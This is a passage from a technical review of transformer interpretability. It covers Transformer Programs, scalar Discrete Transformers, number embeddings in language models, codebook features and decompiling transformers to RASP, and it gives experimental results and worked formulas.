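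Unlike reversal, ranking may be beyond what these models can express. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct ranking program by hand, but it needs a lookup table whose inputs are the count and first position of every symbol. For sequences of length N over V symbols, the table has roughly N^V entries, or about 262,000 for N = 8 and V = 6. Each lookup table in Friedman and colleagues' experiments has only two input variables. A smaller solution may exist, but until someone finds one, we can't attribute all of the ranking errors to training.

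### When the softened model is better than the program

The audit also shows that an extracted program can be much less accurate than the softened model it comes from. After 71 of 500 passes through the data, one addition model had a sequence accuracy of 90.50%. Lee and colleagues extracted the program from that checkpoint and ran it on 5,000 additions, and it got all the answer digits right in only 14.16% of them.

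The first score requires the right digits and the right filler symbols in the unused positions after the answer, while the second requires only the right digits. The first score is therefore stricter, so the gap would probably be at least as large if both used the same definition.

If the run followed the usual schedule, the temperature was still about 1.3 at that point, so later layers could depend on mixtures that disappear when the choices become discrete.

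Further training lowers the temperature but doesn't preserve the accuracy, and the same run ended at 56.12%. On the double histogram task, all five models passed 99.89% while their choices were still soft, but finished at 32.01%, 92.10%, 77.28%, 96.90% and 100.00%. The inputs were one-hot vectors throughout, so the drop in accuracy came entirely from hardening the choices inside the model. A learned word code would add another set of choices to harden.

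### Checking every input

To look for errors, Lee and colleagues used an existing tool that translates a trained model and the definition of its task into logical constraints. A solver called Z3 then searches for an input that satisfies the constraints and produces a wrong answer. They counted an error only after running the Python program on that input and seeing it fail. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the program is correct for the input length checked, provided the translation is accurate.

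The final programs for reversal, brackets, ranking and addition each failed on at least one input. The reversal program gets 99.79% of sampled sequences right but turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. The selected models for the histogram, the double histogram and sorting made no errors on the inputs checked.

The solver soon becomes too slow as inputs get longer. For the double histogram, it took about 100 minutes to check inputs with six symbols and a start marker. With one more symbol, it hadn't finished after eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length instead. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) connects verifying programs in C-RASP, a related language, to checking programs in Lustre, for which efficient tools already exist.

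### How much the readable code helped

The histogram error best shows why readable code is useful. Two short excerpts show that the count is right, that the label is missing, and that the error comes from the training data. Someone studying an ordinary transformer could also have found the wrong answer and the missing label, but would have had much more trouble confirming that the count was correct.

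The code was less important for the repairs. Lee and colleagues credit the diagnosis with motivating the new histogram data, but they say they analysed the code after choosing the training changes. The wrong answers all involved large counts, which would have been enough to suggest the same fix. The examples with ties likewise came from an earlier look at the ranking errors. Running a model on every possible input does not require reading the model, so the strongest result in the audit could also have been obtained for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

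Oosterlaar and colleagues hoped to read their programs to see whether a model that handles longer sequences has learned the real algorithm. They could not draw conclusions because the flow of information was too hard to follow, though they say their inexperience with RASP may have been part of the reason.

These tasks are also unusually easy to check, because each has an exact definition and few possible inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹²⁰ different 30-word sentences, and nobody can write down a rule for identifying the names in them, so the solver and the exhaustive run would have no correct answer to compare with the name-finding program's output.

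## Numbers and order: what categories discard

One-hot inputs keep the symbols of a small task distinct, but they don't encode which number is larger or by how much. A model that needs order or amounts has to learn them from examples, unless the designer gives it real numbers alongside or instead of the categories.

### The integers 0 to 7 as categories

Suppose each integer from 0 to 7 is encoded as a one-hot vector of length 8. Any two different vectors differ in exactly two entries, so the distance between them is √2. This makes 3 as far from 4 as from 7, whereas on the number line the distances are 1 and 4.

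A model that receives eight numbers as separate categories has to learn "less than" as a table of 64 cells, one for each ordered pair, with a 1 in the 28 cells where the first number is smaller. Each cell is a separate fact, so examples that compare 2 with 5 don't help with 2 and 6. For the integers from 0 to 999, the table has a million cells. If the model receives the numbers as real values instead, the single rule b − a > 0 covers every pair, including pairs that never occurred in training.

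Sorting relies on this comparison, because a token's place in the sorted list depends on how many smaller tokens there are. An attention head in a Transformer Program can't represent the table, since each row of its predicate matrix has only one 1. Seven heads could split the table between them, with the first matching each number to the one just below it, the second to the number two below, and so on. The program would then have to add up the seven results.

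### Heads that add instead of copying

Transformer Programs do have a limited way to handle amounts. Friedman and colleagues give every position an extra input, a number fixed at 1, and add numerical heads that sum such numbers:

cᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ vⱼ

Sᵢⱼ is 1 if position j matches position i under the head's predicate matrix and 0 otherwise, and vⱼ is the number at position j. If every vⱼ is 1, the result is the number of matches. An ordinary attention head averages instead, so it would return 1 whether there were two matches or five. A numerical head that finds no match returns 0.

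The results are always whole numbers within known limits. With eight positions, a count runs from 0 to 8, so a lookup table that takes two counts as input has 9 × 9 = 81 cases. A head in the second layer can sum the first layer's counts, giving at most 8 × 8 = 64.

Such a lookup table outputs a category again. In one program for the double histogram, a head counts how often a token occurs, and a table returns 4 for counts of 0 or 1 and 0 for larger counts. The classifier treats a 0 as evidence for the answers 1 and 2. This is a sensible guess, because if one symbol fills much of a short sequence, few others can occur equally often. But the program can no longer distinguish a count of 2 from a count of 7 from the table's output alone.

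Friedman and colleagues also trained programs without any numerical variables. The accuracies, in percent of output tokens, were:

| Task | With numerical variables | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 83.20 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 55.89 |
| Rank by frequency | 75.69 | 64.13 |
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.75 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 99.99 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.43 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09 | 99.17 |

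Scores fell only on the three tasks that depend on counting. The histogram result is the most convincing, because programs with numerical heads have scored close to 100% on that task in every repetition. The fall on the double histogram looks larger, but scores on that task vary so much between seeds that chance could explain part of the fall.

A score of 83.20% may also require less counting than it seems to. A categorical head attends to its own position only when no other position matches, so the position it copies can show whether a token appears more than once. In a random sequence of seven tokens drawn from six symbols, answering 1 for tokens that appear once and 2 for all others would be right about 74% of the time.

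The bracket tasks are the surprise, since the natural method is to count unclosed brackets. On inputs of 16 positions, the programs can apparently manage by recognising patterns instead. One published program, for example, looks for an opening bracket directly followed by a closing bracket of the wrong type.

### A residual stream of named numbers

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) goes further. Its Discrete Transformer keeps the separate, named variables of Transformer Programs but makes each one a single real number instead of a one-hot vector. If the input token is 5, the first variable is 5.0. Each attention head and feed-forward unit appends one scalar to the stream.

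The wiring here is discrete, while the values stay continuous throughout training. Each module learns to pick particular variables from the stream, and each head learns to copy from one position. Training starts with soft choices and gradually hardens them, using the mixture of softmax and sparsemax from Adaptive Transformer Programs.

A scalar input suits numbers because it preserves the order of values such as 3 and 4, which a one-hot vector discards. It doesn't suit words, because the integers that identify them are arbitrary and would impose a false order on words such as "dog" and "dogs".

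Attention needs an extra step because multiplying two scalars is a poor way to compare them. With a query of 4, a key of 4 would score 16 and a key of 7 would score 28, so the largest key would always score highest. Zhang and colleagues therefore use piecewise linear encoding to turn the chosen scalars into vectors. They divide the range of the training data into bins and learn one vector for each boundary. A number between two boundaries gets a weighted average of their vectors.

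Suppose the boundaries are 0, 4 and 8, with the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The number 3 is three quarters of the way from 0 to 4, so it becomes (0.25, 0.75, 0), and 7 becomes (0, 0.25, 0.75). With 4 as the query, the scores are 1 for the key 4, 0.75 for 3 and 0.25 for 7. The head can now match a particular number, and nearby numbers score higher than distant ones. The model also adds a learned bonus for each relative position, so a head can attend to the previous position regardless of the numbers.

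These vectors serve only to choose a position. Once a head has chosen, it copies the original scalar from there.

### From a trained model to a formula

The learned boundary vectors are hard to read, so Zhang and colleagues don't translate a head's weights into a rule. They run the model on validation data and compare where the head looks with two possible patterns:

- **Fixed offset.** The head nearly always copies from the same distance back, such as the previous position.
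- **Windowed extreme.** The head copies the largest or smallest value among the last few positions.

A head gets one of these labels if its agreement with the pattern exceeds a set threshold. Some heads fit neither pattern. In the cases Zhang and colleagues traced, nothing later in the model used such a head's output, so the missing label didn't matter. But the list of patterns limits what the method can explain. The researchers had to extend the method by hand for two extra tasks: looking up a value by its key and averaging everything so far.

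The feed-forward units are small networks that usually read two scalars and write one. The researchers record each unit's inputs and outputs, then use symbolic regression to find a short formula that fits them. The program they use, PySR, searches by repeatedly altering and recombining candidate formulas. Limiting a unit to two inputs keeps the search manageable but rules out some functions. On the parity of three bits, a small model with two inputs per unit had an error of 0.469, while one with three inputs per unit had almost none.

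The output is a weighted sum of all the scalars. Starting from this sum, the last step drops the scalars with very small weights and replaces each remaining variable with its pattern or formula until only input tokens are left. The result only approximates the model, whereas the code from a Transformer Program matches its model exactly.

### Parity as arithmetic

One of the tasks is to output 1 if the last two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. This is the exclusive-or that defeats a plain sum of weights. Let a be the current bit and b the previous one, which an attention head copies from one step back. The extracted program computes

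u = 3.57(b − 0.41)(a − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56u + 0.17a + 0.17b

Multiplying this out gives roughly 0.99a + 0.99b − 2.00ab + 0.01. The small deviations come from rounding the printed coefficients, and Zhang and colleagues simplify the program to

output = a + b − 2ab

| a | b | Extracted program | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
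| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0 |

The product ab adds the interaction that a sum lacks. For this task, though, a four-row lookup table would be easier to read than the formula, because parity does not depend on the numerical order of 0 and 1.

Taking the larger of two numbers is a better advertisement for scalars. The simplified program is

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If a is 7 and b is 4, this gives 4 + 3 = 7, and if a is 2, it gives 4 + 0 = 4. A lookup table would need 64 entries for the integers 0 to 7 and couldn't list all cases for real numbers.

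A model could have learned a different formula from the one extracted. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward units, the model found the maximum with a windowed-extreme head instead. In a simulation of a spring, the usual program was yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. After they hid the last two outputs, the model learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁, which follows from substituting the first formula into itself. Both formulas are correct, so we can't infer from one program how another model solves the same task.

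### Comparison with programs from recurrent networks

The earlier method, MIPS, extracts programs from recurrent networks by approximating their internal states with integers. Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from its 2024 benchmark and copied its scores from the original publication. Of the 24 integer tasks, MIPS solved 21 perfectly and the Discrete Transformer solved 20. These are the four that the Discrete Transformer missed:

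| Task | MIPS | Accuracy | Error of the program | √(training loss) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary division by 3 | not solved | 0.67 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Motion in a magnetic field | not solved | 0.02 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Balanced brackets | not solved | 0.98 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Binary addition | solved | 0.99 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, which suggests that the trained networks were already making these mistakes and that translating them into code added few new ones. The mistakes probably have different causes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a head copies one scalar at a time, so combining information from many positions takes more layers as sequences grow.

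The clearest gain from using scalars was on five other tasks with real-valued data, such as the height of a falling object. MIPS can't handle these tasks, but the extracted programs had errors between 0.0000004 and 0.009.

However, the benchmark is favourable in two ways. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR can't easily express, such as recognising a palindrome. In tasks that require a running total, the model also receives its own earlier answers as input, so it only has to add the next number to the last total. Transformer Programs don't receive their earlier answers when they count.

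### Number patterns in ordinary language models

Ordinary language models receive numbers as tokens with learned vectors, rather than as scalars or categories. Llama 3, for example, has a separate token and learned vector for each integer from 0 to 999. In 2024, Levy and Geva reported that models encode numbers digit by digit in base 10, and Zhou and colleagues found repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings. Also in 2024, Engels and colleagues found that the vectors for weekdays and for months lie in order around circles.

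A pattern with period T places the number n at the point (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)) on a circle. With a period of 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a point, so the position gives the last digit. On this circle, 9 is next to 0. With a period of 2, the position separates even numbers from odd ones.

These patterns are very common. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found the same wave-like number embeddings across different language models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, in older word vectors such as GloVe, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text.

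But a periodic pattern doesn't guarantee that the last digit is easy to recover. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, on the same text and fitted linear classifiers to their number embeddings. The classifier for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer's embeddings and about 0 on the LSTM's (0 is guessing and 100 is perfect), although the LSTM had the stronger pattern. The pattern only requires numbers ending in 3 to have a different *average* from numbers ending in 4, and the groups overlap if individual numbers scatter widely around those averages.

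The classifier's accuracy seems to depend on the context in which numbers appear. When Fu and colleagues replaced each number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to the original frequencies, the transformer kept the periodic pattern but the classifier fell to chance.

### Whether the weekday circle is a circle

Patterns in the text itself explain the circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces a circle in word embeddings. The circle remains even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months.

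In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway around this circle. To test this, they copied part of the model's internal state from a month question into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases the model then output the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. The addition uses periods of 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12.

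The weekday circle may not be continuous either. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the vector for a weekday around the circle in equal steps at an early point in the same model and measured how later layers responded. The response changed little near each of the seven days and quickly between them.

They also tested whether the positions between days represent time of day. Mentioning a time of day moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction that did encode time of day changed it by one to two hours.

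This result favours categorical inputs, since a variable with seven values would record the states that seem to matter and lose only which days are neighbours. But it may not carry over to quantities such as colour or temperature, because weekdays are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues found that the model's scores for the seven day names account for a substantial part of the effect.

### What a digit-by-digit code could keep

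A designer could give each number from 0 to 999 three categorical variables with ten values each, one per digit, so that 407 becomes 4-0-7. No two numbers would collide, and a reader would understand every value immediately. Such a code would keep some of the structure in ordinary embeddings and lose the rest:

| Structure | In a three-digit code |
| --- | --- |
| Separate digits | Kept exactly |
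| Periods of 2, 5 and 10 | Kept, because each depends only on the last digit |
| Periods of 20, 50 and 100 | Kept, but only in the last two digits together |
| Nearness on the number line | Mostly lost |
| Overall size | Available only by comparing digits in order |
| Circles of weekdays and months | Needs separate variables, which don't record neighbours |

Losing the nearness of numbers can mislead. The numbers 399 and 400 share no digits, while 399 and 999 share two. Counting shared values, which can be used to judge similarity between word categories, would therefore make 399 seem closer to 999 than to 400.

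"Less than", however, now takes three tables of 100 cells each instead of one with a million. A model can compare the hundreds digits first, then the tens if the hundreds are equal, and then the ones if the tens are equal too. A single head in a Transformer Program still couldn't make this comparison, because it compares only one variable at a time.

Losing a number's overall size matters because ordinary models seem to represent it. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes earlier work that found a linear component alongside the periodic ones, and argues that models encode numbers more precisely than that work suggested. A designer could restore size by including one scalar with the three digits.

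The existing experiments on text don't show whether any of this would help. The name-finding model's news sentences, for example, no longer contained digits, so there were no number values to discard.

### A continuous embedding that a person can see

If there are few enough real-valued inputs, they can be readable without names or categories. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer whose embeddings have only two coordinates, so a flat plot shows each one completely. The vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After each plus sign, the model must output the most recent even number. In the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the answer after the final plus sign is 6.

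In the plot of the trained embeddings, the six even numbers are spread out near the top, the five odd numbers are bunched together in the centre, and the plus sign is far from both. This matches the task, which requires the model to distinguish the even numbers from one another but lets it treat all odd numbers alike. A categorical code could do the same by giving each even number its own value and all odd numbers a shared one. The embeddings approximate that collision by placing the odd numbers close together without making them identical.

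The model represents positions in the order in which they occur. When it adds a position to a token, a later copy of an even number gets a higher attention score than an earlier copy, so the plus sign attends most to the most recent one. Here a continuous input represents order directly, without a table of which position comes before which.

The plot would still be readable if it were rotated, because the reader relies on distances between points rather than on the meaning of either axis. Turning it by 45 degrees would change every coordinate, but the odd numbers would still be bunched together.

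Mahajne and Moldwin also coloured every point of the plane by the token the model would predict from there. The lower half contains a separate zone for each even number, and attention moves the vector for the plus sign into the correct zone. Readers can therefore see from the map what the model would predict if the vector moved elsewhere, which a list of top words can't show.

The evidence comes from one training run on one artificial task with 12 tokens. The method also depends on each token having only two coordinates. The standard name-finding transformer uses 128 numbers per token, so any flat plot would leave out most of the distances, and two words that looked close together might be far apart in the model.

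## Discreteness added to or extracted from ordinary transformers

Transformer Programs can't explain an already trained model, but two other approaches start from a standard transformer. The codebook features method limits the vectors inside a pretrained model to sums of entries from a finite list, then trains the model further. Decompilation leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for a short program that computes the same thing.

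Both approaches mainly concern hidden states or whole computations, not the input table. Codebook features keep the ordinary embedding, so the first layer still receives a dense vector. Decompilation multiplies the embedding table into the weights applied to it, so the input becomes the token's one-hot vector again.

### Replacing an activation with its nearest codes

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) uses vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entries in a learned list. It quantizes activations, the vectors that attention heads and feed-forward layers produce, so "bank" can get different codes in different sentences. Compositional codes instead quantize a fixed embedding table.

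A codebook contains C vectors, usually 10,000. For an activation a, the model computes the cosine similarity with every code,

sim(a, cᵢ) = a · cᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

and passes on the sum of the k most similar codes instead of a. Suppose the codes are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the activation is (3, 1). Their similarities to it are 0.95, 0.89 and 0.32. With k = 1 the output is (2, 0), and with k = 2 it is (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1).

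The activation (6, 2) points in the same direction, so it would select the same codes and give the same output. A code is either on or off, whereas a feature in a sparse autoencoder can have any positive strength. Tamkin and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a reader may overlook information carried by weak continuous features. They also worry that on/off codes are a poor fit for graded properties such as sentiment.

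Each attention head can have its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before it enters the residual stream. A feed-forward layer can have one acting on its output in the same way, but the residual stream remains dense.

Picking the nearest codes is a hard choice, so it has the same training problem as the argmax. The solution is again a straight-through gradient. In the backward pass, training treats the codebook's output as if it were identical to its input, so the error signal still reaches the layers below. The selected codes receive a gradient too, and the other codes receive none. The full loss is

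L = L_next token + λ · MSE(codebook output, a), with λ = 1

The second term pulls the selected codes towards the activation they replace. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without this term the codes could keep growing and make training unstable. The term changes only the codes, because letting it change the activations as well damaged the model.

Choosing eight codes out of 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, which Tamkin and colleagues compare with the 16,384 bits in a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each. But each layer of their largest model has 16 heads, each with its own codebook, so the fairer figure is 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits per layer, still less than a tenth of the vector's 16,384.

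### A machine with 100 states

To check whether codes correspond to real features, the researchers built a task with a known hidden structure. A randomly generated machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moves from each state to one of ten successors with equal probability. The model reads the state numbers digit by digit, so 18, 00, 39 becomes 1 8 0 0 3 9. To predict well, it has to work out which state the machine is in.

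The model was a transformer with four layers and vectors of 128 numbers. "Valid moves" is the share of transitions in its generated sequences that the machine allows:

| Codebooks on | Codes per codebook (k) | Next-digit accuracy | Valid moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
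| Heads and feed-forward layers | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

The machine's moves are random, so about 46% is close to the best possible accuracy on single digits, and the share of valid moves is a more informative measure. Using one code per head barely reduces performance, but it leaves the feed-forward outputs continuous. With one code everywhere, more than a third of the moves are invalid, and it takes 128 codes per codebook to get close to the original. Tamkin and colleagues interpreted the version with one code everywhere, so their findings apply to a model that does the task much less reliably than the original.

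In the transformer's last three feed-forward layers, some codes switched on for one particular state, and others for a particular digit after a particular state. There are 686 state-and-digit combinations but only 128 neurons in a layer, too few for each combination to have its own. When a state code was on, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. The best single neuron, with its threshold set to catch the same share of cases, reached 70.5%.

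To test whether the model uses these codes, they replaced the codes for the current state with those for another state and let the model continue from there. Over 500 random transitions, replacing the codes in the feed-forward layers moved the predictions almost entirely to those for the other state. Replacing the codes in only one feed-forward layer, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect.

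The first feed-forward layer is the closest this experiment comes to a discrete input. In this architecture, the layer receives the token's embedding before attention has added anything, so with ten digits it has only about ten possible inputs. Only 11 of its 10,000 codes were active, and they activated for individual digits. The codebook turned the dense embedding back into something close to a categorical variable with one value per token.

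In later layers, several states often share a code. These states tend to have similar next digits, so this resembles the collision between "when" and "date" in the question classifier. In both cases, the model merges items that it can confuse with little effect on its predictions. Some other codes followed no pattern that the researchers could recognise.

### Loss and accuracy in language models

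Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, a one-layer model with 21 million parameters on children's stories and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. Lower loss is better, and accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly:

| Model | Loss | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, 21M, no codebooks | 1.57 | 59.27% |
| Stories, 21M, heads, k = 8 | 1.66 | 57.91% |
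| Stories, 21M, feed-forward, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| Wikipedia, 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| Wikipedia, 410M, heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| Wikipedia, 410M, heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| Wikipedia, 410M, feed-forward, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| Wikipedia, 410M, feed-forward in 16 slices, k = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| Wikipedia, 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75% |

The abstract calls the drop in performance "modest", which is fair for the stories. But in the larger model, eight codes per head raise perplexity from about 11.1 to 15.5. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters does about as well, so adding the codebooks hurts performance roughly as much as removing 60% of the parameters. Allowing 64 codes per head reverses more than half of the increase in loss, but gives a reader eight times as many codes to look up.

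Even with k = 8, the model uses a lot of codes. Its 24 layers of 16 heads have 384 codebooks containing 3.84 million codes, and 3,072 codes are active at every token. Looking up the codes also slows the model down. The 410-million-parameter version generated text at about half its normal speed, even with a fast search library.

The model needs to adapt to its codebooks. When the researchers froze the larger model and trained only the codes, its accuracy was 31.22%, compared with 46.16% for the full method in the same set of tests. They acknowledge that the codes therefore describe the fine-tuned network, not the original. Someone who wants to know why an existing model gave a certain answer can't be sure that its codebook version reached the answer in the same way.

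### Reading the codes and switching them on

Some codes in the larger model are easy to label. One is active on months after a preposition, one on names that start with "B", one on years in the 2000s and one on units of area. To compare codes with neurons, Tamkin and colleagues wrote a text-matching rule for each code in a set of simple-looking codes, and measured how well each code's activations matched its rule. The codes had over 30% higher average precision than the best neurons. The researchers note in the paper that the comparison somewhat favours the codes, because they picked codes they could already interpret and wrote the rules to fit them. They add on the Stanford AI Lab blog that many codes in the larger model look uninterpretable at a glance.

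Listing the words that share a code can also mislead. In the story model, a code for fighting is sometimes active on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel". The researchers suspect that the model stores information on nearby tokens and later retrieves it through attention. The value of a discrete input code at least belongs to the word itself.

To change the topic of generated text, they looked for codes that were active on more than half of a passage's tokens and picked out by hand the ones that seemed to track a topic. They then switched these codes on at every token, in one of two ways. They either replaced the least similar of a head's eight codes with the topic code, or replaced all eight with copies of it. The table shows how many texts mentioned the topic:

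| Topic | No change | One code per head | All codes in a head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

Switching on the video-game codes after the opening "The war was fought" produced a passage about a game's release and reviews. In the story model, switching on one code per head raised mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65% and of fire from 2.5% to 100%. The published version, *Codebook Features* (2024), also reports steering the gender of pronouns.

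The effect is large, but the measure is crude. A text counts as being about football if it contains a word such as "player" or "league", so some of the texts may be about other sports. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests that each setting had only about 40 texts. The experiment also tests only topics, which are among the easiest properties to detect from single words.

### Codebooks beside a frozen model

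Later work leaves the model unchanged and trains a codebook on its stored activations. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces a word's vector at layer 8 with one code from a codebook of about 400, and trains a decoder to predict the vector at layer 12. During training, it samples from the five nearest codes, favoring nearer ones, so that more of the codebook gets used. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) uses a similar encoder, codebook and decoder to reconstruct a single layer of a frozen model.

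In the cross-layer method, the decoder can also use the encoder's output from before quantization. The codes therefore don't have to contain everything the later layer needs, and a good reconstruction is weak evidence that they do.

Garg and colleagues tested the codes by removing the direction of the most important one from the vector that represents a whole text. A small classifier, trained on the unedited vectors, then predicted the label. On film reviews with the language model RoBERTa, its accuracy fell to 7.8% with the cross-layer codes, 9.5% with a codebook on layer 8 alone, 22.7% with the better of two sparse autoencoders, and 62.7% with clustering. The first two results are too close to separate, and on toxic comments with the same model, clustering did better than the cross-layer codes. Film reviews have only two labels, so a classifier with no information would be right about half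 the time. An accuracy of 7.8% means the edit made the classifier mislabel almost every review, which is a stronger effect than deleting a concept should have.

They also asked 14 people to guess the model's verdict on 19 film reviews from a word cloud, without seeing the review. The cloud showed the words that shared a code with the review's most important word. People guessed correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 54.1% for word clouds from clustering, and agreed with one another far more often. This is one of the few tests in this field of whether people can predict a model's behaviour from a discrete feature. It covers one binary label and 19 texts, though, and Garg and colleagues list the small number as a limitation.

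### Rewriting a trained model as a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* goes in the opposite direction and extracts a program from a transformer that had no special training. The method applies to models built like GPT-2, which add a vector for the position to the embedding of each token. It translates such a model into a new dialect of RASP, whose programs start with two variables:

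- **token**, a one-hot vector with one entry per vocabulary item
- **pos**, a one-hot vector with one entry per position

"Select" and "aggregate" again act as an attention head, an element-wise operation replaces a feed-forward layer, and "project" turns a variable into scores for the next token. Each step creates a new named variable, as in a Transformer Program.

"Aggregate" averages with an ordinary softmax, so later variables usually aren't categories, unlike in a Transformer Program. If a head attends equally to "a", "a" and "b", the result is 0.67 for "a" and 0.33 for "b". Each entry is a real number, but it still belongs to a particular token, so a reader knows what it stands for.

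### How the embedding table disappears

Let tᵢ and pᵢ be the one-hot vectors for the token and position at place i, E the embedding table with one column per token, and P the table of position vectors. The stream starts as Etᵢ + Ppᵢ. If Q and K are a first-layer head's query and key matrices, its score for looking from place i to place s is

(Etᵢ + Ppᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (Etₛ + Ppₛ) = tᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tₛ + three terms that involve positions

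The matrix in brackets has one row and one column per token. Since tᵢ and tₛ are one-hot, the first term picks out a single entry, which is the score one token gives another, and the dense embedding no longer appears.

In the farm example, "cow" was (3, 1) and "horse" was (3, −1), with the second coordinate standing for "gives milk". Suppose a head multiplies the second coordinates of the two words. The combined matrix is then:

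| Query | Key: cow | Key: horse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cow | 1 | −1 |
| horse | −1 | 1 |

A reader doesn't need to know what either coordinate means to see from the table that each animal attends to its own kind. These tables also avoid the rotation problem, because rotating the model's coordinates doesn't change them. When E is replaced by RE, Q by QRᵀ and K by KRᵀ, the product becomes EᵀRᵀRQᵀKRᵀRE, and both copies of RᵀR cancel.

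The same step works at the output. If V is the matrix through which a head writes and U is the unembedding, then UVE is a table of how much attending to each token raises the score of each possible next token. For later layers, the method multiplies the matrices along each path from the input. It can't do this for a feed-forward layer, which is non-linear, so it keeps the layer as a function of the named variables.

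Each token has a distinct input representation, but the method doesn't group tokens into categories. The sorting task below has 150 numbers, so each table has 22,500 entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head's table would have 2.5 billion entries, and someone would have to group the tokens before reading it.

### The assumption about layer normalization

The algebra requires each step between the embedding and the score to be linear, but transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. Layer normalization subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ(x), which is different for every input. The method replaces this division with a learned constant:

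((x − x̄) / σ(x)) · γ + β  →  (x − x̄) · γ′ + β

The constant γ′ can then go into the neighbouring matrices along with the embedding table. The researchers cite earlier work in which fine-tuning removed the need for the varying term in trained language models with little downside. They don't fine-tune their own models, but instead check whether a version with constants still gives the same answers. If it doesn't, the decompilation fails.

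If the assumption holds exactly, the translated program gives the same outputs as the transformer. But it is far too long to read, because it has a separate variable for every path through the model. One layer with four heads becomes 56 lines, and four layers with four heads become 16,201,616.

### From 16 million lines to three

The second half of the method looks for a much smaller program that behaves almost the same:

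1. **Pruning.** Each connection gets a trainable gate, and training removes as many connections as it can while keeping the outputs close to the original model's. A learned constant takes the place of whatever a removed connection used to carry. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes whole components and then the separate paths through the ones that remain.
2. **Simplifying functions.** The method tries to split each feed-forward layer into functions of one variable and to replace those with standard ones, such as "keep only the largest entry".
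3. **Simplifying tables.** It replaces score tables with named rules, such as "the key equals the query", where this hardly changes the outputs. Otherwise it looks for a sparse table of whole numbers.

For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the 56-line and 16-million-line programs both shrink to the same kind of three-line program. It averages the one-hot vectors of all tokens and outputs the token with the largest share.

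Standard rules replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the feed-forward functions in the final programs. A person has to interpret the rest from pictures of the tables and examples of inputs and outputs.

The program for nested brackets shows what this involves. The task is to list the symbols that may come next when "a" opens a bracket, "b" closes one, and brackets can be at most four deep. In slightly simplified form, the program is:

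```
shares = aggregate(token)
allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
prediction = sigmoid(allowed)
```

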